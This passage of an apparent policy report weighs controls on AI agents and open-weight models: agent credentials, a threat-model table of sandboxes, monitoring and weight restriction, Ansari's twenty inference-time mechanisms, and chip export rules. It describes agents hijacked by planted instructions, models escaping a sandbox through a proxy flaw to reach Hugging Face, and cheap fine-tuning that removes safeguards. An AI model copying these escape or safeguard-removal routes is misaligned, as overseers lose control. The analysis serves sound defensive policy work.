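3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
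4. If the signature is valid, the site applies its own rule for that address. It can let the agent in, limit how often it visits or block it.

The provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because sites recognise it by its web address. The agent and the site do not need any earlier relationship. With a key and a web address, a person running an open-weight model at home could take part as easily as a large company.

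A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another, and the protocol does not try to prevent this. It is meant to help honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

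The minimum signature covers only the site's name, the agent's own web address and a time limit, which should not exceed 24 hours. Even if the agent is honest, someone who intercepted a signed request could reuse the signature on another page of the same site, with different contents, until it expired. Agents can also sign the exact page and a fingerprint of the contents, and an online shop would be wise to require both before accepting an order.

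The protocol is still a draft. The version dated 1 September 2026 is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expires in March 2027 (Meunier and Major). Meunier works for Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google, so the protocol has backing from companies that could bring it into wide use.

### Delegation from a person to an agent

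Web Bot Auth does not establish whether anyone has given the agent permission to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action. The credentials build on OAuth 2.0, the protocol people use when they let an app read their calendar, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about who has logged in.

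Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book a flight for no more than $400. She logs in to an identity provider, such as her email provider, and receives a signed token that identifies her. She also registers the agent there, and a second token describes it. She then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it. The agent presents all three tokens to the airline, which verifies them before it sells the ticket.

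The traveller could instead paste her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to the budget, but a malicious web page might override that instruction. With a delegation token, the airline stores the card and can refuse a $4,000 ticket even if someone has tricked the agent.

This works well for a spending limit, but many instructions are harder to turn into a rule. South and colleagues distinguish between limiting tasks, such as "draft a financial report", and limiting resources, such as folders or databases. An ordinary program can reliably enforce a list of folders, but it cannot easily judge whether an action is part of drafting a report. They therefore recommend resource limits as the foundation. The user would describe the limits in plain language, a model would translate them into formal rules, and the user would check the rules before they took effect. They leave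 the question of how reliably models can do this translation to later work.

The identity provider in this design may learn a lot about where people send their agents. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the holder can present directly, revealing only what is needed. The traveller might prove that she is an adult without giving her name. But the older protocols already have well-tested methods for renewing and revoking tokens, and developers would have to rebuild those methods at scale for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues expect that a mixture of the two will often be most practical.

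Agents also hand work to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes cryptographic limits that stop permissions from growing as agents pass them on. If the travel agent has another agent compare hotels, it can give that agent some of its own permissions but none that it lacks. Another design in the survey records the session's history so that it can reject forbidden combinations of actions. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other may leak the list.

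Payment companies have started to build similar systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties the user's signed approval to the contents of the transaction, so an approval for one flight cannot be used to buy another. Researchers have proposed an addition that would stop anyone from using the same approval twice. Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have one that standardises checkout.

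### What a valid credential proves

A service that receives a credential needs to verify that nobody has altered it, that its stated author issued it and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, show how existing cryptography could verify all three. They add that the service must also trust the credential's author, and that a verifiable credential may still be inaccurate. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model's risks, so a credential linking to that document would have been genuine but out of date.

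Certificates of good behaviour can be misleading. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, possibly because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified. Safety certificates for agents could fail in the same way, especially since nobody yet has a reliable way to test how an agent will behave in every situation.

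A delegation credential makes a more limited claim, that a particular person or company is responsible for the agent. Its reliability depends on how carefully the identity provider checked who that is. An email account may lead only to a pseudonym, while a government document usually leads to a real person. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a cryptographic key by itself guarantees neither the operator's physical identity nor the integrity of the agent's code. The paper's prototype adds a biometric check on the user and a cryptographic proof of which program ran. A user could still pass the check and then lend the credential to someone else.

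A credential can show who is accountable for an agent's actions, but it does not make those actions harmless. The manufacturer's tricked agent is a genuine agent acting for a real company, so it could carry a credential and still send the partner the customer database. The credential is useful mainly afterwards, when the partner can contact the manufacturer and block that agent without blocking all the others. Courts may still have to decide who pays. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority someone gave it.

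Credentials may deter some misuse, because a fraudster acting under their own verified name would be taking a considerable risk. A fraudster with stolen credentials takes less of a risk, and an innocent person may get the blame. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

### Agents without credentials

In one scenario in *IDs for AI Systems*, a user sets up an agent to run a telephone scam, and it creates further agents to make the calls. If each one carries an ID that links back to the first agent, the telephone company's records can lead the police to the user. But the user could run the agents on their own machine and give them no IDs. In that case, IDs would stop the user only if the telephone company refused to connect calls from agents without them, which Chan and colleagues suggest it could do.

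It is hard for a site to refuse an unidentified agent that logs in with its owner's password and clicks through the ordinary website, because the agent may be indistinguishable from the owner. NIST considers this problem especially difficult for consumer services. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, have become unreliable. A site trying to exclude every unidentified agent might end up requiring all visitors to prove who they are, or at least that they are human.

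Such a demand would especially burden people with good reasons to browse anonymously, like an employee reporting a crime at work or someone hiding from a violent partner. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowing, and conclude that tying agents to identities may not suit every use. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers give criminal investigators information about customers. Alternatively, a credential could reveal only that some real person is responsible.

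The 2024 paper recommends that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how many requests they can make, and reserve stricter requirements for activities with large effects, such as making big payments and contacting people. This distinction seems sensible. Banks already have to identify their customers, so asking whose agent is making a transfer takes away little anonymity, far less than asking the same of everyone who reads a news site would.

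Services could also attract agents instead of excluding them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes separate channels for agents, with simpler interfaces and higher limits than the human website. These advantages would give honest operators a reason to use the channels. In an emergency, such as a worm spreading from agent to agent, a service could close its agent channel without shutting out human visitors. An attacker could still avoid the channel by imitating a person.

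People who run their own models have no hosting company to issue credentials for them, so if services required IDs, they could be locked out or forced to use a hosted model. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites, as a possible pattern for a similar service for agents. An attacker could get such a credential as easily as anyone else. The issuer could ask for an identity document first, but that would deter many of the people who run their own models for privacy.

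## Threat-model analysis: which adversaries each control covers

A credential that anyone can get will not stop an attacker, but it can help a bank find the owner of an agent that made an honest mistake. Sandboxes, tool mediation and API monitoring also work much better against some adversaries than others. A threat model describes who might cause harm and what they control, so people can use it to check whether a control would still be in place when that adversary acts.

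The table shows how well the four runtime controls and weight restriction protect against six adversaries. We use "adversary" for any source of harm, including an unintentional one such as an agent that deletes the wrong folder. "Good" means a properly configured control would prevent or limit most of the harm, "partial" means it helps only in some circumstances, and "none" means it has no real effect. The ratings are judgements based on how the controls work and who operates them, and testing could show that some are wrong.

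| Adversary | Sandbox | Tool mediation | API monitoring | Agent identity | Weight restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that errs | Good | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Agent hijacked by hostile text | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Malicious customer of a hosted model | Partial | Partial | Good, but weaker against skilled customers | Partial | Partial |
| Malicious operator of a private copy | None | None | None | Partial | Good before release, none after |
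| Developer who retrains published weights | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Good before release, none after |
| State | None | None | Partial | None | Partial |

The rows group adversaries by position, but people in the same position can differ greatly in ability. The operator of a private copy might be a teenager with a laptop or a criminal group with hired programmers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing adversaries by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang argues that developers often test a model without stating what they assume about these attributes, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare.

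### Agents with a willing operator

An agent can misread an instruction and delete a folder without anyone having tricked it. The sandbox and tool mediation both rate "good" against such mistakes because the operator wants them in place and the agent is not normally trying to get around them. The sandbox keeps most folders out of reach, and the mediator can require approval before a deletion. API monitoring helps less, since the provider is looking for misuse and a request to delete a folder looks ordinary. An agent's credential lets the affected service find the owner and cut off access, but it doesn't prevent the mistake. Keeping the weights closed lets the provider repair or withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but doesn't in itself make an agent less likely to make mistakes.

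The "good" rating for sandboxes is less certain when the agent is a skilled hacker. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that models had escaped their sandbox during an internal hacking test. They found a flaw in a proxy, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test, and it took around ten days to identify the problem. The models' weights were closed, so restricting access to them did not prevent the break-in.

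An attacker who hijacks an agent chooses its actions and will look for one that the policy allows. If the manufacturer's agent sends the customer database to an approved partner, it breaks no rule of its sandbox or mediator. Both controls still reduce what the attacker can reach, so they rate "partial" rather than "none".

Providers can also screen what an agent reads. Ansari describes classifiers that Anthropic runs on screenshots when its model operates a computer. If they detect planted instructions, they steer the model towards asking the user for confirmation. But customers can opt out, and Anthropic has not published the classifiers' accuracy. A delegation credential can enforce a limit, such as the $400 ceiling on a flight, but a hijacked agent can still buy the wrong flight within that limit. Restricting access to weights has no real effect on this threat, because open and closed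 models both have to read the hostile text to do their work.

### Customers of a hosted model

API monitoring is the main defence against a malicious customer, because the provider runs it. It is less effective against skilled customers, who can disguise their requests or spread them over many accounts.

A sandbox or mediator restrains a malicious customer only if the provider runs the tools as well as the model. In May 2026 OpenAI offered its own sandbox for agents, while the other three vendors that Ansari studied mostly gave customers guidance on building one. A customer who builds a sandbox can also remove it. Some malicious customers only want text, such as a convincing letter to a fraud victim, which they can send themselves. They don't have to give the model any tools, so they can avoid both the sandbox and checks on agents' identities. Identity checks would still hamper a customer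 who wanted agents to contact thousands of victims.

Weight restriction makes a ban from a hosted service more effective, though it does not stop anyone from sending the model a harmful request. A banned user can download an open-weight model and carry on, but loses access to a closed one, at least until they open another account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They can do this privately, where no provider would notice the failed attempts. Monitoring and weight restriction therefore strengthen each other against this adversary, and neither is much of a substitute for the other.

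### Private copies and authority over the machine

A sandbox works because the agent has fewer rights on the computer than the person who set it up. The operator of a private copy of the model controls that setup, including which programs run on the machine, how the model connects to its tools and whether anything checks its requests. A sandbox or a mediator therefore limits the operator only for as long as the operator chooses to keep it in place.

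A law could require everyone to install a sandbox, but someone planning a serious crime would probably ignore it, and nobody would see the violation. A sandbox could constrain the hardware's owner only if someone else controlled the hardware.

API monitoring fails more simply, because no request reaches a provider. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) compares its approach with that of a companion framework written mainly for models whose developers control deployment. The companion framework manages intermediate risks through customer checks, API filters and oversight of where models run. All three require the developer to control access to the model, which is no longer possible once the weights are published. This is a significant concession because one of the two organisations behind the open-weight framework, the Chinese company Z.AI,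 publishes open-weight models itself.

Restricting access to weights can stop an adversary from running a private copy of a model, but only if the restriction starts before the weights are public. Mishcon de Reya argues that restriction makes attacks harder for less capable attackers but does very little against anyone who can train a model or steal one.

Many people who download a model would not misuse it, and some who would like to can't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated users. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models also need substantial computing power to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. A model the size of Kimi K3 is far too big for a laptop, but smaller models will run on one, and they are improving too.

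### Controls that belong to a target or a supplier

The operator of a private copy controls one machine, but many serious crimes require some resource beyond it. Whoever owns that additional resource can set conditions on its use, whatever model the operator is running.

Some controls are run by the target of the attack. A bank, for example, decides which customers and agents it admits, how large a transfer it allows without a phone call, and how quickly it repairs its software. An attacker cannot switch off these measures from their own computer. Agent identity rates "partial" against private copies because an operator can choose not to give an agent a credential, but a website can refuse agents that lack one.

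In other cases the owner is a supplier. A model can describe a dangerous organism but cannot make its DNA, and a company that makes DNA to order can check each sequence before accepting the job. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks of this kind among the defences that help a society withstand misuse of AI. A cloud company can likewise ask who is renting its chips. This helps against people who want to run a very large model but don't own the hardware, although renting out a machine does not by itself let the company see what the model is doing.

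These controls also have gaps. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate needs only an ordinary messaging app to do harm with it. A small clinic with old software is a target but may have few defences available. Each target also has to protect itself, whereas a developer who withholds the weights protects all of them from that model.

Still, third-party controls can replace some weight restriction in a way that an operator's own sandbox cannot. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the danger a release creates against the harm that society can absorb, so the same model might be acceptable only where defences are strong. But published weights cross borders. If DNA companies in one country check their orders and those in another do not, an attacker will prefer the companies that don't check.

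### Developers who retrain published weights

Retraining can remove a model's refusals, but it doesn't change the software around the model. According to Ansari, a sandbox or mediator in the harness can survive retraining unless the retrainer also controls the harness. A hosting company's separate filters, rate limits and power to close accounts survive unless the retrainer also controls the hosting platform. Sandboxes, tool mediation and API monitoring therefore each get a "partial" rating for a retrained model on somebody else's platform. A retrainer who runs the model on their own hardware is in the same position as any other operator of a private copy.

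Agent identity rates "none" because a credential identifies whose agent is acting but ordinarily doesn't show what has happened to the model's weights. An honest company could accidentally weaken its model's refusals and keep the same credential.

Once a model is public, ordinary users' lack of skill is a weak barrier to misuse, because others can do the retraining for them. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and they consider the interaction between these groups more important than any one group. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that developers have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

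Withholding the weights prevents most but not all of this, because some companies sell retraining as a service for their closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to compromise the safeguards of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting weights misses the core of the problem. This goes somewhat too far, since OpenAI could still monitor how customers used the retrained model and withdraw it, which the developer of an open-weight model could not do.

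### States

A state with its own data centres is the hardest adversary to restrain. It can run models without a sandbox or mediator. It can also issue genuine passports and register real companies, so its agents can carry valid credentials. API monitoring helps only if the state's employees use a foreign company's hosted model, and they would presumably do so under false names.

Weight restriction rates "partial" because some states can train a powerful model themselves, while poorer states might depend on models that others have built. In Anthropic's July post, Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its armed forces and security services and never publishes. Rules about open weights would not affect such a model. As for poorer states, Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might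 help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Closed weights and careful monitoring may matter a good deal against such a state, unless it steals the weights.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, covers similar material in much finer detail. It examines controls used during inference, when a trained model is answering requests. Ansari started with 27 candidates and kept the 20 that had at least one academic source, evidence from vendors' documents and a clear difference from the others. Of these, six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven enforce limits. He then rated each for readiness on a four-point scale.

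| Readiness | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (15) | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | Accounting for each request; accounting for reasoning and stored text; tracking the region that serves a request; customer identity and request tracing; signing of tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved sources; visible reasoning; access licences; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; sandboxes for tools; off-switches |
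| Near-term (2) | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling | Classifying workloads from a model's internal activity; attestation that a model ran in a secure enclave |
| Requires research (2) | Key parts are missing, and may take five to ten years | Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer; hardware certificates for each answer |
| Speculative (1) | No production version exists | Monitoring the power and cost of each request |

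Sandboxes and tool mediation each have a direct counterpart in this list, and several entries cover parts of API monitoring. Agent identity barely appears. Ansari considered delegation chains that check whether agents are following their user's intention, but left them out because he found only one academic source and no vendor selling them.

To see whom the mechanisms would work against, he crossed three levels of capability with four roles. The developer trains the model, the deployer operates it, the user sends it requests, and the fine-tuner modifies it. For each of the twelve combinations, he rated every mechanism adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable. The number of adequate mechanisms, out of twenty, was as follows:

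| Role | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Fine-tuner | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The numbers for developers are predictably low because controls on a model in use mostly do not apply to the person training it. Coverage is best against ordinary users, whom vendors had in mind when they built these systems.

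Ansari rates no mechanism adequate against a highly capable deployer such as a state. He rates seventeen inadequate and three partial: enclave attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits. He includes rate limits because he thinks a state would still have to use a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, which seems doubtful if it has large data centres of its own.

A mechanism can also be rated "adequate" without being able to stop an attack. The three mechanisms rated adequate against the most capable users are two forms of accounting and the signing of tool calls. All three do their jobs well, but they only keep or authenticate records, so a provider would need other mechanisms to block a harmful request.

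Because Ansari rated commercial services, the nine adequate ratings against a low-capability deployer apply to an unskilled company using a commercial platform, not to an unskilled person with a downloaded model. The controls with these ratings include sandboxes and output filters, which anyone running a private copy can leave out.

Ansari rates output filters inadequate against fine-tuners from medium capability upwards. Action permissions, sandboxes and off-switches fall from partial to inadequate at high capability. He scored these mechanisms as if they depended on the model, giving no credit for parts outside it that might survive fine-tuning, so his grid is harsher than the "partial" ratings in the table of six adversaries. He may be too generous to reports of capability tests, which he rates adequate against fine-tuners at every capability level, reasoning that a test would reveal the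 change. He admits that a capable fine-tuner could skip the test or submit a different model for it, and marks these ratings for reconsideration.

To check some of the readiness ratings, Ansari asked an engineer who had not been involved in the work to rate seven randomly chosen mechanisms without seeing the original ratings. They agreed on five, and the engineer was one step more cautious on the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, one changed rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

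This check modestly supports the claim that most of the mechanisms are ready. Nobody re-rated the grid of adversaries, so the check does not support it, and the finding about states rests on one person's judgement. However, it is hard to dispute the main reason for that finding, which is that a state can run models outside any platform.

### The conditional substitution principle

Ansari also asks when one control can replace another. In an earlier paper, he rated twenty hardware controls, such as tracking chips and slowing them remotely. Nine of the inference-stage mechanisms each do much the same job as one of those hardware controls. For example, a provider can limit how many requests a customer sends, or a regulator can have the customer's chips slowed.

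For these nine, his "conditional substitution principle" holds that a regulator gets comparable coverage from acting at either stage if two conditions are met. Most of the activity the regulator cares about must take place at the stage it covers, and developers must have limited ability to trade computing power in training for computing power in use.

The second condition often fails. A developer can train a model just below a legal threshold, then make it more capable by letting it reason for longer or choose the best of many attempts. A rule that applied only to training would miss this added capability, while a company could get around a rule that applied only to use by moving some of the work back into retraining.

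When the conditions fail, Ansari expects more to depend on three inference-stage mechanisms that use evidence from hardware: tracking the region that serves a request, restricting that region, and certifying each answer. A fourth mechanism, the mathematical proof, has a hardware counterpart that works too differently to replace it. The other seven, including output filters, action permissions and sandboxes, have no hardware counterpart, so the principle does not apply to them.

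Ansari compares inference-stage controls with hardware controls, not with limits on who may download a model, so he does not establish when runtime controls can substitute for restricting weights, though the name might suggest he does. His few remarks on restricting weights suggest that runtime controls are not a substitute. He relies on other measures, including hardware controls and export controls on weights and chips, to address the gaps that inference-stage governance leaves against states and skilled fine-tuners, and he describes inference-stage governance as a complement to those measures.

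### How much displacement matters

A provider that blocks a malicious customer has not necessarily prevented the harm, because the customer may switch to a private copy. A simple model shows how much this matters. The reduction in harm from a control such as API monitoring is

s · d · (1 − r · q)

where:

- s is the share of harmful attempts that meet the control;
- d is the share of those attempts that it blocks;
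- r is the share of blocked users who move to private copies;
- q is the harm they can do there, relative to what they would have done on the original service.

Suppose there are 100 equally harmful attempts, with s = 0.8, d = 0.9 and q = 0.8. These numbers are invented for illustration. Eighty attempts meet the control, and it blocks 72 of them. The final result depends heavily on r:

| Share who move (r) | Attempts that move | Harm done on private copies | Overall reduction in harm |
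|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 28.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 64.8 | 51.8 | 20% |

The control blocks the same 72 attempts in every row. If most blocked users move to private copies, improving the control hardly helps. With r = 0.9, raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the reduction only from 20% to 22%. Lowering q is much more effective. If private copies were so much weaker that q fell to 0.3, the reduction would be 53% even with r = 0.9. Weight restriction can have this effect by keeping the most dangerous models out of private hands, so API monitoring is more effective when the best models are closed, though this benefit shrinks as published models catch up.

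The model treats all blocked users alike, which probably overstates the control's benefit, because people with the skill to run a private copy are also likely to be more dangerous. If only a tenth of blocked users move to a private copy, but they would have caused half of the harm, the reduction is 43%, not 66%. If private copies allowed more harm than the original service, q could exceed 1, and with enough displacement the control would increase harm.

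Gomes argues that r depends on what else people can use. If a government restricts access and offers no alternative, he expects demand to move to informal channels and foreign providers. Subsidised access to a monitored cloud would keep more users, such as universities and small companies, where auditors can see them, but he concedes that people who specifically want to avoid scrutiny would still leave. Those people matter most in a model of harmful attempts. Gomes prefers a third arrangement, in which weights circulate freely and hardware controls check how people use them.

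Researchers have directly measured only one of the four terms, d. They can send known attacks to a safeguard and count how many it stops, though real attackers may adapt in ways the test did not include. Nobody has a good estimate of s, because an attempt on a private copy leaves no record with a provider.

No one has measured r for malicious users either. Gomes relies on indirect signs, such as a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That suggests people get around bans, but employees who use these tools for ordinary work are a poor guide to how criminals behave.

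Evidence on q is also indirect and comes from comparing what open and closed models can do. Zhang reports that in August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. If harm rose in proportion to scores on that test, q would have been close to 1. The relationship is probably less simple, because a small difference in ability could decide whether an attack works.

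## Feasibility studies: reaching copies run on private machines

A customer whom a provider has blocked can switch to a private copy only with access to a machine that can run it. Machines that can run the largest open-weight models are expensive, so some researchers want governments to regulate the companies that rent out computing power, or want limits built into the chips.

### Who can run a leading open model

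Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026. According to APXML's *GLM-5.2*, it has 744 billion parameters and a permissive licence with no regional restrictions. To run quickly, a model's weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to the chips that do the calculations. Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but users can shrink the file by quantisation, which rounds each parameter to fewer bits and costs some quality. Eight bits make a byte, so the memory in gigabytes (GB) is:

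parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A top consumer graphics card has 32 GB of memory. A typical AI server has eight accelerators, which are chips designed for AI. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 accelerators has 1,128 GB in total, or 141 GB per chip.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for GLM-5.2's weights | Share of the server's memory | Consumer cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 132% | 47 |
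| 8 | 744 GB | 66% | 24 |
| 4 | 372 GB | 33% | 12 |
| 2 | 186 GB | 16% | 6 |

These figures are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and heavily compressed files usually keep some parameters at higher precision. Cyrus' *GLM 5.2 local hardware requirements* gives 245 GB for a 2-bit version, and cites a reviewer who wanted the 4-bit version because a 3-bit one did not feel like the same class of model. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 GB even at 4 bits, which is more memory than the whole server has.

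A patient user can manage with much less. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters to generate each token (a word or piece of a word), according to the blog post *GLM-5.2: The Most Powerful Open-Weight Model Yet*. Most of the weights can therefore sit in ordinary computer memory, which is slower but cheaper than graphics card memory. In the Hacker News discussion *GLM-5.2 – How to Run Locally*, a user called segmondy described running a 4-bit version at home on a machine with 512 GB of ordinary memory and two older graphics cards. The machine produced about six tokens a second and had cost $2,400, before hardware prices rose sharply. The speed is plausible. At 4 bits, 40 billion parameters take up 20 GB, and a server with that type of memory can read roughly 150 GB a second, so it could produce at most seven or eight tokens a second.

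Six tokens a second is enough for one person asking questions, but an agent that writes 1,000 tokens at each step would take nearly three minutes per step. Someone who wanted agents to attack thousands of companies would need far better hardware, which is expensive to buy, especially where export controls apply. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of NVIDIA's newer B300 accelerators. Buyers outside China presumably pay much less. Renting is cheaper still for short jobs. Assuming each accelerator rents for $4 an hour, a server with eight would cost $320 for ten hours, or about $23,000 for a month.

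Small models need none of this. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fits on an ordinary laptop. Gomes gives the example of Qwen3.5, an open-weight family from February 2026 whose smaller models came with compressed versions and instructions for running them locally.

Rules for rented hardware therefore matter most for people who want to run a large model fast and don't own suitable machines. Such rules could make a private copy much less useful for a big hacking campaign, but they would hardly affect someone who needs one good answer about a pathogen and can wait an hour for it.

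### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari summarises, argue that the US government should require companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development to identify their customers too. Heim and colleagues generalise the argument and propose that these companies act as regulatory intermediaries with four roles. As a securer, a cloud company might protect the models stored in its data centres; as a record-keeper, it might record who rented which chips and for how long; as a verifier, it might check whether a customer's stated purpose was true; and as an enforcer, it might cut off customers who broke the rules.

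Chips suit this kind of control better than files do. Sastry and colleagues, whom Gomes quotes, call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are hard to hide, their owners can turn customers away, and inspectors can count the chips. A file that anyone can copy has none of these three properties. The supply of chips is also concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions with graphics chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

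Some customer checks already exist. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell H200 chips to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe how the buyer checks its own customers to keep banned military and weapons users from reaching the chips remotely. They must also list any intended remote customers in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba. This seems workable for a few large sales, where the need for a licence gives the seller a strong reason to collect the information.

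Egan and Heim were concerned with the development of advanced models, which can take thousands of accelerators for months. Detecting a criminal who rents eight accelerators for an evening would be much harder. A single server is enough to run GLM-5.2, and universities and start-ups rent such servers all the time, so a threshold low enough to flag the criminal would also flag these customers.

The cloud company would also learn little from the check beyond the customer's name. To find out whether a customer was running GLM-5.2, and for what, it would have to inspect the customer's files or the machine's memory. Customers with medical records or trade secrets would have good reason to object. The company could instead keep only billing records and hand them over during a criminal investigation. That would protect privacy better but would help mainly after the harm was done.

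### The US rule of 19 November 2026

The United States has adopted a much broader rule about rented chips, aimed mainly at Chinese companies. Many of these companies could not import the most advanced chips but could rent them in other countries. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS (2026) then announced its own rule on 15 November to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

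Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule still applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days.

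"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each

One server that can run GLM-5.2 uses about 1% of this allowance. The rule also does not apply to a criminal in Ohio, however many chips he rents. It therefore does not control private copies, and BIS did not say that it would.

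The rule could still affect which open-weight models exist in future, because several of the strongest come from Chinese companies that need chips to train them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. The total shows that companies took the rule seriously, but it doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese laboratories lost. The firm expects that these laboratories may train models in China and run them abroad.

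The rule also formally abolished an export-control category for certain model weights, even as the United States tightened a control on computing power. Abolishing the category had little immediate effect because it came from a January 2025 regulation that the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place that many users must pass through and that someone can effectively police. Access to a hosted model can be a poor chokepoint. After a US directive in June 2026 restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time and disabled the models for everyone.

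Chips look more promising. According to an essay in Lawfare, however, the US chip controls are a cautionary tale because the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening restrictions. That is a good reason not to expect too much from the controls, but it does not show that they failed, since the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

### Foreign providers, owned hardware and better small models

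A criminal who fails one cloud company's checks can try a company in another country. The concentration of chips helps prevent this only if the main host countries cooperate, and the two largest hosts are the United States and China. Smugglers also move chips across borders. Gomes cites a US prosecution of a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025.

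People who already own their hardware have no cloud company to check them. Segmondy's home server is particularly hard to regulate because it runs much of the model on an ordinary processor and ordinary memory. A regulator who registered every AI accelerator would still miss most of that machine. Registering every computer with a lot of memory would cover film studios, engineering firms and many hobbyists who have nothing to do with AI.

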